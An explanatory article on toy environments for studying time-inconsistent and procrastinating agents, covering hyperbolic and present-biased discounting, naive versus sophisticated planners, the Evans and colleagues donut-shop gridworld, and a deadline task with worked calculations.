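# Toy environments for measuring time inconsistency and procrastination in agents

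## What makes an agent time-inconsistent, and when is delay procrastination?

A time-inconsistent agent, whether a person or a computer program, makes a plan and later abandons it without having learned anything new. Economists and psychologists use the idea to explain why people put off unpleasant work and give in to temptations they had meant to resist. Computer scientists adopted it when they began writing programs that infer what people want from what they do. Much of this research uses toy environments, which are planning problems with so few places, dates or choices that a researcher can calculate what each kind of agent will do.

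*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes someone who must choose, on 1 February, between doing seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April and eight hours of it on 15 April. The paper supposes that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when 1 April came, most of them would put the job off and accept the extra hour. Neither the job nor what the person knows about it has changed, but the first date is now close. The hours are invented and the paper offers the reversal as common observation, but the toy environments reproduce the same pattern.

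### Planning problems, grids and noise

In a sequential decision problem, an agent chooses several times in a row. At each time step the world is in some state, such as the agent's position together with the number of steps left. The agent picks an available action, and a transition rule determines the next state, with certainty or by chance. A utility function assigns a numerical reward to each state and action, and costs are negative rewards. The horizon, or time budget, is the number of steps after which the episode ends. Planning well requires considering the states that an action makes reachable as well as the next reward.

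In a gridworld, an agent moves around a small map one cell per time step and collects rewards on the way. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, uses a hike as an example. The eastern peak gives a reward of 10, the western peak gives 1, and each step gives −0.1. The cells along the bottom edge represent a steep slope and give −10. The best path runs just above the slope if every step goes where the hiker intends, but with a 10% chance of slipping sideways at each step, the best first move is up and away from the slope.

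That slipping comes from the environment. Agents also make errors of their own, which researchers usually model with softmax noise: the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility). At α = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always taking the best action. A softmax agent makes most of its mistakes when the worse action is nearly as good as the best one. With α = 2 and two actions worth 3 and 2, for example, it picks the worse one about 12% of the time, but if the worse action is worth 0, it picks it only about 0.25% of the time.

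### Discounting, and how a ranking can reverse

An agent that compares rewards at different dates needs a weight for each delay. Under exponential discounting, a reward d steps away has the weight γᵈ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1+kd), where k sets the steepness. With k = 1, the weight halves between today and tomorrow, but between day 30 and day 31 it falls only from 1/31 to 1/32.

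*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the consequence with two sums of money. With k = 1, $100 now has a value of 100 and $110 tomorrow has a value of 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both offers are moved thirty days into the future, the order reverses. The $100 on day 30 has a value of 100/31, about 3.23, and the $110 on day 31 has a value of 110/32, about 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. It keeps to that plan until the $100 is nine days away, when both offers have a value of 10. After that it prefers the smaller sum, and on day 30 it takes it.

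Exponential weights cannot produce this. Suppose that the agent prefers the $100 when it is d days away:

100 · γᵈ > 110 · γᵈ⁺¹
100 > 110 · γ

The delay d cancels out, so the agent ranks the two rewards the same way however far off they are. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 always waits for the $110, and one with γ = 0.5 always takes the $100. The second agent is very impatient but still time-consistent, because it never abandons a plan.

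Dollars are a slightly awkward example. Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice* that these models discount pleasures and pains when they are experienced, and that a person who can borrow and lend should use the interest rate to rank payments on different dates, however impatient she is. A toy environment avoids this problem because its designer assigns the utilities directly.

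The simplest formula that allows reversals is present bias, also known as quasi-hyperbolic or (β, δ) discounting. From the standpoint of step t the agent maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

where uₜ is the reward at step t, δ does the work that γ did above, and β, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything that lies after the current step. If β = 1 the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Otherwise the agent discounts by βδ between now and the next step, but only by δ between any two neighbouring steps further off. The $100 and the $110 therefore change places whenever βδ is below 100/110 and δ is above it. A small bias can be enough. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, sets both parameters to 0.95: a week ahead the larger sum leads by 94.31 to 90.25, and when the week has passed the smaller sum leads by 100 to 99.28.

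The same arithmetic applies to work. Ericson and Laibson use the example of exercise, which has an immediate cost c and a later health benefit b, and set δ = 1. If c = 6, b = 8 and β = ½, exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so the agent naps instead. Judged from today, exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so the agent would like to exercise tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, exercising immediately is again worth −2, so the agent naps again.

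### Naive and sophisticated agents

A discount formula ranks outcomes as the agent values them today, but to choose an action the agent also needs an expectation about its own later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who credit earlier work by Robert Strotz and Robert Pollak, distinguish two extremes. A naive agent expects its later selves to keep to its present ranking. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and plans around them. Both have the same β, which differs from that of a time-consistent agent, for which β = 1. In Evans and colleagues' program, the two agents differ only in the delay they use when simulating a future choice. The naive agent keeps counting the delay from today, whereas the sophisticated agent resets it to zero, as its later self will.

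A three-day example from O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguishes all of these agents. A student must write a paper on Friday evening, Saturday or Sunday. The paper earns a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. On the day of writing, the student misses a televised match worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Let β = ½ and δ = 1. The table gives the value of each writing day, first without bias and then as the biased student sees it on each day.

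| Writing day | Without bias | Seen on Friday | Seen on Saturday | Seen on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 9 | 3 | | |
| Saturday | 10 | 5 | 1 | |
| Sunday | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −4 |

A time-consistent student follows the unbiased column and writes on Saturday. On Friday, the naive student also rates Saturday best (5, against 3 for Friday) and waits. On Saturday, the cost of 8 is immediate and counts in full, so writing that day is worth 1 and writing on Sunday is worth 2.5. The student waits again and writes on Sunday, the worst of the three days in every column that compares all three. The sophisticated student works backwards and sees on Friday that they would wait on Saturday. That leaves a choice between Friday (3) and Sunday (2.5), so they write on Friday.

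That is a day too early by the student's own unbiased ranking. O'Donoghue and Rabin call it preproperation when an agent acts although its unbiased long-run self would wait. The sophisticated student does this out of foresight, giving up the best day to avoid the worst one.

When the reward is immediate and waiting is hard, foresight can leave an agent worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a coupon for one film on one of four Saturdays, with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. The time-consistent agent waits for the last film. With β = ½, the naive agent goes on the third Saturday, since 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would do the same, so on the second Saturday it would choose 5 now over half of 8. It foresees this too, so on the first Saturday it chooses 3 over half of 5 and sees the worst film. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks of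 this kind a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same bias, but whether acting sooner helps depends on the task.

Most people probably fall between the extremes. A partially naive agent knows that it will be biased but underestimates by how much. For example, its true β may be ½ while it expects a later β of 0.7. If the student on Friday expects a later β of at least 8/13 (about 0.62), they expect to write on Saturday, so they wait and end up writing on Sunday, as the naive student does. If they expect a lower β, they write on Friday. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) proves that for any fixed task of this type, a belief close enough to the truth leads to fully sophisticated behaviour. It also shows that no single degree of closeness is enough for all tasks, because there is always a schedule in which a slight misjudgement leads to a large loss.

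### Delay, procrastination and their look-alikes

In everyday speech, any late work may count as procrastination, and scholars don't agree on a definition either. O'Donoghue and Rabin say an agent procrastinates whenever it waits even though its long-run self would act. By this definition, a sophisticated agent can procrastinate knowingly, putting a task off for exactly as long as it foresaw. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, require a broken plan. Their agent procrastinates if it does a task with a lower probability than it had planned, and merely delays if it planned not to do the task and doesn't.

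The broken plan is the more useful criterion here, so procrastination means putting off a task that one had planned to do sooner, when the delay is worse by one's own earlier ranking. The naive student procrastinates in this sense. On Friday the student planned to do the task on Saturday, but did it on Sunday, which is worth 2.5 by Friday's ranking, compared with 5 for Saturday. The time-consistent student also waits past Friday, but only because Saturday is the better day. Waiting can be sensible for many other reasons.

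Changing a plan in response to news is not in itself time-inconsistent. Someone who planned to run on Tuesday but twists an ankle on Monday has no self-control problem when she stays at home. Ericson and Laibson use a definition of consistency that allows for this. It compares what the agent wants, ahead of time, to do on a later date if a given state of affairs holds with what it wants on that date when the state does hold. The runner would have agreed a week earlier that she should rest if she were injured. A naive procrastinator, by contrast, would not have agreed in advance that the student should wait until Sunday when Saturday came.

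A softmax agent with no bias may also delay a task by chance, but such errors usually don't repeat many days in a row. If the agent misses the better action 12% of the time, as in the example above, and each day's error is independent of the others, it will wait five days in a row in about one attempt in 40,000. A naive agent will wait every day until the deadline if its calculation favors waiting each day. The textbook by Evans and his co-authors distinguishes random from systematic deviations in this way, and its examples of systematic ones include a person who always plans to finish early but always finishes just before the deadline. Repeated delay is weaker evidence of bias when an agent is very noisy. An agent that acts or waits with equal probability each day will wait five days in a row in one attempt out of 32.

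The discounting may also be random. *Variable time preference* (He, Golman and Bhatia) studies a model with exponential discounting in which the discount factor varies. If γ varies around 0.91, the agent will sometimes take the $100 and sometimes wait for the $110, without present bias. In people, even a clean hyperbolic curve is ambiguous, because at least part of it may reflect the difficulty of the calculations. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) found that the hyperbolic pattern is associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own answers, and that it appears almost unchanged in tasks that need similar calculations but involve no delay.

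A myopic agent, which plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and replans at every step, can also look time-inconsistent. It may drop a plan because a distant reward or cost has just come within its planning horizon, even if the weights it gives to rewards within that horizon haven't changed.

### Why an observer needs a designed environment

An observer sees only whether the student waits or writes, not the student's plans or beliefs. The time-consistent and naive students both wait on Friday, so the observer cannot tell them apart until Saturday, when only the time-consistent one writes. The sophisticated student writes on Friday, but an observer who doesn't know the costs cannot distinguish this student from one who simply thinks Friday is the best day. Evans and colleagues make the general point that a few observed actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences.

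The designer of a toy environment therefore needs to choose numbers that lead different kinds of agents to act differently. With the original costs, the three students write on three different days. If the cost of writing on Friday were 0 instead of 3, all three would write on Friday, and their choices would reveal nothing about how they differ.

A designer can also add a commitment action, which only some agents want. Commitment removes or penalises a later option, making the plan harder to change. Suppose the student could bind herself on Friday to write on Saturday. This is worth up to 2 units to the sophisticated student, the difference between 5 and 3. The naive and time-consistent students would give up nothing for it because both expect to write on Saturday anyway, though only the time-consistent student is right. Giving something up for commitment is good evidence of foresight, but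 it does not establish present bias. Ericson and Laibson describe models with consistent preferences in which a person gives something up to remove a temptation she would have resisted, because resisting is unpleasant.

These designs work because the environments are tiny. The student's task takes a few lines of arithmetic. The hiker's map has 22 open cells and a budget of 12 steps, so there are fewer than 300 combinations of place and time left. A computer can work back from the last step to find the best action in each. Evans and colleagues computed the probabilities exactly for their own small grid, over a list of candidate values for each utility, discount rate and noise level. Because the predictions for every type of agent are fixed in advance, a researcher can look for the step at which the agents' paths diverge.

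## How does a grid with tempting shops tell planners apart?

In the grid that Evans and colleagues designed, the paths diverge near a donut shop. An agent walks through a few streets looking for a place to eat, and can choose between a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The online textbook by Evans and his co-authors gives the map as code, and it looks like this:

```
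#   #   #   #   V   #
#   #   #   .   .   .
#   #   D2  .   #   .
#   #   #   .   #   .
#   #   #   .   .   .
#   #   #   .   #   N
.   .   .   S   #   #
D1  #   #   .   #   #
```

The agent starts at S and moves one cell up, down, left or right per time step. V is the cafe, N is the noodle shop, D1 and D2 are the donut shops, and # marks a blocked cell. D1 is four moves from the start and D2 is five. The direct road to the cafe takes seven moves and passes beside D2. A second road branches off to the right two cells above the start, avoids the donut shops and reaches the cafe in nine moves.

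The textbook shows the routes of two hyperbolic discounters with the same utilities and the same discount function. The naive agent, called Alice in the paper, walks up the direct road, turns left at the last moment and eats at D2. The sophisticated agent, Beth, takes the nine-move road to the cafe. Evans and colleagues point out that Alice's route is poor whichever food she prefers. If she wanted donuts, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. The map needs two identical donut shops because with only one, an observer could take Alice for someone who simply likes donuts.

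At each shop, the agent receives an immediate utility on arrival, which represents how good the food tastes, and a delayed utility one time step later, which represents how the agent feels after eating.

### The delay index

Both agents run almost the same program. It calculates the expected utility EU of taking action a in state s, when that action lies d steps in the future:

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d+1, a′)]

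The first term is the utility of the action itself, discounted hyperbolically. The second is the average value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. To get a′, the program needs a rule for choosing actions, which is the softmax rule from the previous section with the delay added:

C(a; s, d) ∝ e^(α × EU(s, d, a))

The two formulas call each other until the episode ends. In a talk about the paper, Evans and colleagues explain d as how far in the future the action would take place. When the agent actually moves, d is 0.

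In this notation, the agents differ only in how they predict a′:

- Naive: a′ follows C(s′, d+1).
- Sophisticated: a′ follows C(s′, 0).

The sophisticated agent uses the 0 only to predict the choice. It still discounts from today when valuing that choice, so it can foresee an action and dislike it.

If γᵈ replaces the hyperbolic weight, an agent that makes no errors ranks its options the same way at every delay, so the distinction between planners disappears.

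The textbook's code library, *webppl-agents*, has functions for building gridworlds and agents. The `discount` setting holds k, and `sophisticatedOrNaive` selects the type of agent. An experimenter can therefore change the agent's foresight without changing its preferences.

### A worked example

A smaller version of the map makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the agent starts at the fork where the two roads separate, and D1 is two steps away in the opposite direction. D2 is then three steps away, and the cafe is five steps away by the direct road or seven by the detour. The example leaves out the noodle shop, ignores step costs and noise for now, and sets k = 1.

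Let the donuts pay 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, and let the cafe pay −10 and then 20. Without discounting, the donuts are worth 0 in total and the cafe is worth 10. For an agent that is d steps away, the values are:

Donuts: 10/(1+d) − 10/(2+d) = 10/((1+d)(2+d))
Cafe: −10/(1+d) + 20/(2+d) = 10d/((1+d)(2+d))

| Option at the start | Steps away | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe, direct road | 5 | 1.19 |
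| Cafe, detour | 7 | 0.97 |
| D1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| D2 | 3 | 0.50 |

The naive agent chooses the first row and sets off along the direct road. After one step, the cafe is worth 1.33 and D2 is worth 0.83, so the agent continues. After two steps, it is next to D2. The cafe, three steps away, is now worth 1.50, but D2, one step away, is worth 1.67, so the agent goes in and eats a donut.

Both values rose as the agent approached, but the value of the donuts rose faster. At a distance, the pleasure of a donut and the regret that follows have almost the same weight, so they nearly cancel out. Up close, the pleasure has much more weight.

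At the start, the naive agent had evaluated the corner beside D2 using a delay of 2. Donuts, at a delay of 3, were worth 0.50 and the cafe, at a delay of 5, was worth 1.19, so the agent predicted that it would walk past D2. The sophisticated agent evaluates the same corner using a delay of 0. Donuts are then worth 1.67 and the cafe 1.50, so it predicts that it would go in. It therefore expects the direct road to end at D2, which is worth only 0.50 from the start. D1 is worth 0.83 and the detour 0.97, so it takes the detour.

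An agent that doesn't discount walks straight to the cafe, since 10 is more than 0. An exponential discounter does the same if γ is above about 0.76. Below that, it goes to D1 because it is too impatient to accept the cafe's early penalty. Whatever its γ, it never goes to D2, which offers the same donuts a step later, or takes the detour, which leads to the same cafe two steps later. In this example, D2 and the detour are therefore the routes that distinguish the time-inconsistent agents from every exponential discounter.

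### The detour as commitment

The detour works as a commitment device, even though the map has no explicit "commit" action, because it keeps the agent far from the donuts. On the detour, D2 is always at least three steps away, so it is worth at most 0.50, while the cafe is worth at least 1.07 from every cell. The agent therefore never prefers the donuts on this route and needs no willpower to resist them.

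Collins gives the example of people who know they will eat a jar of cookies if it is in the house. Not buying the jar is their equivalent of the detour.

This route is two steps longer, which reduces the cafe's value from 1.19 to 0.97 by the agent's ranking at the start. As with the student's paper, only the sophisticated agent sees a reason to take the longer route.

Whether the detour makes the agent better off depends on which of its selves ranks the outcomes. The starting self prefers reaching the cafe by the detour (0.97) to what would actually happen on the direct road (0.50), but a self beside D2 would rank the donut first. The textbook describes this as a kind of conflict between generations, in which the earlier self does better if the agent is sophisticated and the later selves do better if it is naive.

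The sophisticated agent can avoid temptation only if the map offers another way. If the designer removes both D1 and the detour, the sophisticated agent still foresees that it will turn into D2, but it has no better route and ends up there like the naive agent. An observer then can't tell the two agents apart from their paths. Evans and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent will also choose inconsistently when tempting states are unavoidable.

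### The time budget

A designer can rule out the detour by adding a time limit, without changing the map. Suppose the agent in the example must reach a shop within six moves. The direct road to the cafe takes five, so the undiscounted agent still walks there, and the naive agent still sets off for the cafe and gives in at D2. The sophisticated agent can no longer take the detour, which was its best option, so it compares D1 (0.83) with the donuts it would end up eating at D2 (0.50) and goes straight to D1.

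This last agent would most like to reach the cafe by the direct road, and eats at D1 only because it knows it would never get past D2, though an observer might think it loves donuts and has no interest in the cafe. Evans and colleagues describe Beth responding the same way when the long road is missing. They add that if the cafe is good enough, she will correctly predict that she can resist, and take the direct road.

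If the limit is three or four moves, no agent can reach the cafe. The naive and sophisticated agents both choose D1, and so does the undiscounted agent if each step carries a small penalty, because D1 is the quickest way to end the walk. To test for foresight, a designer should compare limits of six and seven moves, since only the sophisticated agent behaves differently between them.

The textbook changed its own map in a similar way. In an earlier chapter, where agents did not discount, the time budget was 9 steps. The detour takes 9 steps, so an agent taking it would have used up all its time on the way. In the chapter on time inconsistency, the budget is 11, and the sophisticated agent reaches the cafe with 2 steps left.

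### Step costs and noise

In the example so far, walking has carried no penalty. An agent that doesn't discount is therefore indifferent between the two roads, since reaching the cafe by either one gives a total reward of 10. It might take the detour, and an observer would then mistake it for a sophisticated agent. A small penalty per step makes it prefer the direct road.

The cost per step must not be too large, however, because the detour is also the longest walk. In the example, the sophisticated agent goes to D1 instead of taking the detour once the cost exceeds about 0.127. The naive agent sets off for the cafe as long as the cost is below about 0.46. Above that, it also goes to D1, and its path no longer shows a change of mind.

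Softmax noise makes the step cost harder to choose, because the two best options are close in value. The table shows how often two noisy agents take the detour when α = 10 and the budget is seven moves.

| Cost per step | Undiscounted agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 56% |

With the low step cost, almost half of the undiscounted agents look sophisticated. With the high step cost, few of them do, but many sophisticated agents now go to D1. No step cost solves both problems at this level of noise. The designer can instead increase the payoffs, which has the same effect as reducing the noise, or watch the same agent over many episodes. The textbook mostly avoids this problem by giving its agents a very high α. With α = 1000, as in its hiking example, a step cost of 0.01 keeps the undiscounted agent on the direct road practically every time.

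The naive agent still mispredicts its own behavior when its choices are noisy. With α = 10 and no penalty per step, it starts out expecting a 99.9% chance that it will walk past D2. When it reaches the corner, it enters D2 84% of the time.

### Why each shop pays twice

Each shop on this map needs two payoffs. A simpler design with one payoff per shop, received on arrival, would not be enough, even though hyperbolic discounting can reverse a choice between two single payments, as it did with the $100 and $110.

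Suppose that the donuts pay x and the cafe pays y, both on arrival, and that k is still 1. The naive agent sets off for the cafe only if the cafe beats D1 at the start:

y/6 > x/3, so y > 2x

It gives in beside D2 only if the donuts beat the cafe there:

x/2 > y/4, so y < 2x

No payoffs satisfy both conditions, because a cafe good enough to attract the agent away from D1 is also good enough to keep the agent from going into D2.

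Steeper discounting can make the naive agent give in at D2, but only for a narrow range of rewards. With k = 2, y must be between 2.2 and 2.33 times x. No value of k produces the sophisticated agent's detour. The agent prefers the detour to D1 only if y/x is above (1+7k)/(1+2k), and D2 is a temptation only if y/x is below (1+3k)/(1+k). These conditions can't both hold, because the first bound is larger than the second for every positive k.

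Splitting the payoff solves the problem by making the donuts' value depend much more strongly on distance. At long distances, the donuts' value is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance, while the cafe's is roughly proportional to the inverse of the distance. Evans and colleagues say they split the payoff into immediate and delayed utilities so that the model can represent options that are especially tempting when the agent can get them soon.

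### Leaving a shop and turning back

The split payoff works only if the agent has to accept both parts. The textbook's map sets `maxTimeAtRestaurant` to 2, so an agent that enters a shop stays for two time steps and receives one part of the payoff in each. The episode then ends.

Suppose instead that the agent could leave after the first step. It would eat the donut and avoid the regret, so donuts would be worth 10. At the start, D1 would have a value of 3.33 and the cafe 1.19, so both inconsistent agents would go directly to D1 without ever forming a plan to visit the cafe that they could later abandon.

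A longer stay causes the opposite problem if the shop repeats its second payoff. With three steps in a shop, the cafe would give payoffs of −10, 20 and 20, and the donut shop 10, −10 and −10. From the corner beside D2, the cafe would be worth 4.83 and the donuts −0.83. The naive agent would then walk past the donuts, and the map would no longer contain a temptation.

The setting `noReverse` prevents the agent from stepping back into the cell it just left. The hiker in the previous section could turn around, but agents in the textbook's later gridworlds can't. In the worked example, the rule changes none of the three paths because no agent would turn around anyway. With slightly different payoffs, agents could behave strangely without the rule.

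Suppose only the cafe is on the map and its second payoff is 18 instead of 20. A naive agent stands one step from the door. Going in is worth −10/2 + 18/3 = 1.00. Stepping back and then returning takes three moves and is worth −10/4 + 18/5 = 1.10, so the agent steps back. From two steps away, going straight in is worth 1.17 and taking another detour is worth 1.00, so it walks towards the door. When it is one step away, it has the same reason to retreat as before.

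The agent paces outside the cafe and goes in only when the time budget leaves no room for another turn. At every turn, it plans to enter in three moves. This is procrastination, which a task with a deadline and no streets produces much more simply. On the shop map, it would interfere with studying how the agent responds to a tempting alternative. A step cost of more than 0.12 would also stop the pacing, but that is close to the level at which the sophisticated agent abandons the detour.

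The ban adds a little computation because the program must record the previous cell as part of the state, along with the agent's position and the time left, to identify the illegal move. The ban also doesn't prevent every wasted journey, since the two roads form a ring of ten cells and an agent could walk all the way around it without reversing. From the textbook's starting point that would take twelve moves, so the budget of 11 rules it out.

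### How narrow the useful range is

The three paths separate only if the cafe is good enough to plan for but not good enough to resist donuts for. With the first payoff of the cafe fixed at −10 and the donuts unchanged, the second payoff determines what happens in the worked example:

| Cafe's second payoff | Undiscounted agent | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17.5 | Cafe, direct | D1 | D1 |
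| 17.5 to 18.75 | Cafe, direct | D2 | D1 |
| 18.75 to 20.83 | Cafe, direct | D2 | Cafe, detour |
| Above 20.83 | Cafe, direct | Cafe, direct | Cafe, direct |

In the last row, even the naive agent keeps to its plan. It is just as biased as before, but it now prefers the cafe at every point on the road. An agent that passes D2 may therefore still have a strong bias, outweighed by an even stronger preference for the cafe.

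The detour also depends on the discount rate k. If the second payoff stays at 20, the sophisticated agent takes the detour only when k is between about 0.87 and 1.42. At lower values the donuts no longer tempt the agent at the corner, and at higher values the cafe is too far away to compete with D1. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that Alice's and Beth's paths require a narrow range of utilities, which matters when an observer tries to infer preferences from those paths.

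The designer can widen the range by moving the shops. On the textbook's full map, D1 is four steps from the start instead of two, so it is less attractive. With the same payoffs and k = 1, the naive and sophisticated agents reproduce the textbook's two routes. At the start, the detour is worth 0.82 and D1 only 0.33, which gives the sophisticated agent a much clearer reason to choose the detour. The three paths now differ for any second payoff between 15.75 and 20.83. The upper limit is unchanged because the donuts are still one step from the corner and the cafe three.

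On the full map, the detour passes the noodle shop, so the shop's reward has to be small. An agent one step from the noodles is still five steps from the cafe, and from there the cafe is worth 1.19. If the noodles gave a reward of more than about 2.4 on arrival and nothing afterwards, they would become a second temptation, and the detour would no longer protect the agent.

### A short-sighted agent on the same map

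An agent can also end up at D2 without any discounting. Suppose a myopic agent in the worked example adds up only the payoffs within the next three steps and receives a tiny penalty for each step. At the start, it counts both of D1's payoffs, which cancel out. It also counts the 10 that D2 gives on arrival but not the −10 a step later, so it heads for D2. At the corner, it counts both of D2's payoffs, which add up to 0. But it counts the cafe's −10 and not the 20 that follows, so it still goes into D2.

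This path is identical to the naive agent's, although the myopic agent never planned to visit the cafe, so a single walk on one map cannot show which kind of agent took it. A second map, with every shop one step farther from the start, can separate them. On this map, the myopic agent counts the 10 from D1 but not the −10, and D2 is beyond its horizon, so it goes to D1. The naive agent values D1 at 0.50 and the cafe at 1.07, so it still sets off for the cafe and gives in at D2.

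## How does a task with a deadline produce last-minute work?

One unpleasant job with a deadline can make an agent abandon its plan, without the two roads and well-placed donut shop that the shop map uses. The textbook by Evans and his co-authors calls its version of this task the Procrastination Problem and uses it to test what an observer can infer from a late finish.

Each day, the agent either waits or works. Working gives a reward of −w that day and completes the job. One step later, the agent receives a reward R, minus a small amount ε for each day it waited. The code makes this deduction only when the agent receives R, so waiting has no immediate penalty, and an agent that never works ends up with a total of exactly 0.

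In the textbook's version, w is 1, ε is 0.1 and the time budget is ten steps. The agent can usefully start on any of the first nine days, but if it started on the tenth, the episode would end before the reward arrived.

### The naive agent's waiting rule

Suppose a naive agent with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kd) has already waited n times. It compares working today with working tomorrow:

Today: −w + (R − nε)/(1+k)
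Tomorrow: −w/(1+k) + (R − (n+1)ε)/(1+2k)

Putting the job off makes the effort look smaller, because its weight falls from 1 to 1/(1+k). It also makes the reward look smaller, but by less, because the curve is already flatter there. The agent waits if tomorrow's value is higher, which rearranges to:

w(1+2k) > R − nε + ε(1+k)/k

The rule still holds if the agent can plan to start later than tomorrow. Moving the job from j to j+1 days ahead looks better to the agent only if w(1 + 2k/(1+kj)) exceeds the same right-hand side. This expression shrinks as j grows, so an agent that sees no gain in waiting until tomorrow sees none in waiting longer.

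On the last useful day, waiting is worth 0 because the agent can no longer earn the reward. It therefore works if today's value is positive:

R − nε > w(1+k)

Each wait lowers the right-hand side of the waiting rule and leaves the left-hand side unchanged. An agent that waits on the first day therefore has even more reason to wait on the second. Without noise, a naive agent either starts on the first day, starts on the last useful day or never starts.

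### Nine days with three agents

If R is 4.5, k is 2 and the textbook's other numbers stay the same, an agent that doesn't discount works on day 1 and gets 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, because each day of waiting would lower its payoff by 0.1.

The naive agent values working on day 1 at 0.500 and working on day 2 at 0.547, so it waits. On day 2, working immediately is worth 0.467 and working on day 3 is worth 0.527, so it waits again. It waits on each of the first eight days. On day 9, working is worth 0.233 and waiting is worth 0, so it works. Its undiscounted total is 2.7.

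This is procrastination judged by the agent's own ranking on day 1, when it planned to work on day 2 and valued working on day 9 at only 0.136.

The sophisticated agent has to reason backwards from the deadline. The last three columns of the table show this reasoning, which starts in the bottom row and moves up.

| Day | Work now | Naive plan: work tomorrow | If the agent waits, it will work on | Value of that | Sophisticated choice |
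|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.547 | Day 2 | 0.547 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.527 | Day 4 | 0.400 | Work |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.507 | Day 4 | 0.507 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.487 | Day 6 | 0.371 | Work |
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.467 | Day 6 | 0.467 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.447 | Day 9 | 0.268 | Work |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.427 | Day 9 | 0.329 | Wait |
| 8 | 0.267 | 0.407 | Day 9 | 0.407 | Wait |
| 9 | 0.233 | | Never | 0 | Work |

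The agent would work on day 9, so on days 7 and 8 it would wait. On day 6 it would work, because waiting three days for day 9 is worth less than doing the job immediately. The same reasoning leads back to day 1, when the agent waits because it correctly expects to work on day 2, and its total is 3.4.

On day 2, the sophisticated agent also prefers working on day 3, which it values at 0.527, to working immediately. It works on day 2 anyway because it predicts that on day 3 it would wait again, until day 4. The naive agent makes the same comparison but wrongly expects to work on day 3, which leaves it 0.7 worse off than the sophisticated agent.

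### Changing the discount rate

With the other numbers fixed, the naive agent's behavior depends on k as follows:

| k | When the naive agent works | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.83 | Day 1 | 3.5 |
| About 1.83 to 2.7 | Day 9 | 2.7 |
| Above 2.7 | Never | 0 |

The waiting rule with n = 0 gives the first boundary, and the last-day rule with n = 8 gives the second. A tiny increase in k around 1.83 can therefore move the work from the first day to the last. An agent with k = 1.8 is also biased, but it works on the first day, exactly as an agent that doesn't discount would.

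When k is above 2.7, the naive agent still plans on each of the first eight days to do the work, but on day 9, when it must work or lose the reward, it doesn't work. The sophisticated agent finishes the task for any k below 3.5 because it foresees the day on which it would stop being willing to work and starts before then. When k is above 3.5, even working on day 1 has a negative value for both agents.

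### Why exponential discounting doesn't do this

An exponential discounter values working today at

X = −w + γ(R − nε)

and values working j days later at γʲ(X − γjε). If X is positive, the later value is smaller, because the agent discounts it and also loses the waiting cost. If X is negative, every later value is negative as well. The agent therefore works at once or never. In the example, it works on day 1 if γ is above 1/4.5, or about 0.22, and never works if γ is lower.

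Lecture notes from UC San Diego state that, for an exponential discounter, anything worth doing next week is even more worth doing now, other things being equal. An exponential discounter may sensibly wait if the job will be easier tomorrow, but the Procrastination Problem rules this out by keeping w the same every day.

Impatience alone doesn't explain the naive agent's delay. With k = 2, the agent gives a reward one step away a weight of 1/3. An exponential discounter with γ = 1/3 gives it the same weight and also values working on day 1 at 0.5. But it values working on day 2 at only 0.16, so it starts immediately. The agents behave differently because a second step of delay divides the exponential weight by 3 again but lowers the hyperbolic weight only from 1/3 to 1/5.

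### What the deadline contributes

The naive agent waits because it always expects to work the next day, a reason unrelated to the deadline. The deadline matters because it eventually removes the option of working the next day. The next table keeps k = 2 and R = 4.5 and changes only the number of useful days.

| Useful days | Undiscounted agent works on | Sophisticated agent works on | Naive agent works on |
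|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| 8 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 8 |
| 9 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 9 |
| 15 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 15 |
| 20 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Never |

An extension doesn't change when the undiscounted agent works. The sophisticated agent works on day 1 or day 2, depending on the deadline, because each change in the deadline changes which later days it can rely on itself to work. An extension can therefore raise its undiscounted total from 3.4 to 3.5 or lower it from 3.5 to 3.4. The naive agent uses all the extra time unless the deadline is so late that the reward no longer justifies the effort. By day 20, waiting would have taken 1.9 off the reward, leaving 2.6, which is less than the 3 the agent needs to make immediate effort worthwhile.

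Without a deadline, the naive agent never works at all. For the first 24 days, it plans to start the next day. It then plans slightly later starts, and from day 31 it no longer considers any date worthwhile. The economist George Akerlof described a similar experience with a parcel that he kept intending to post.

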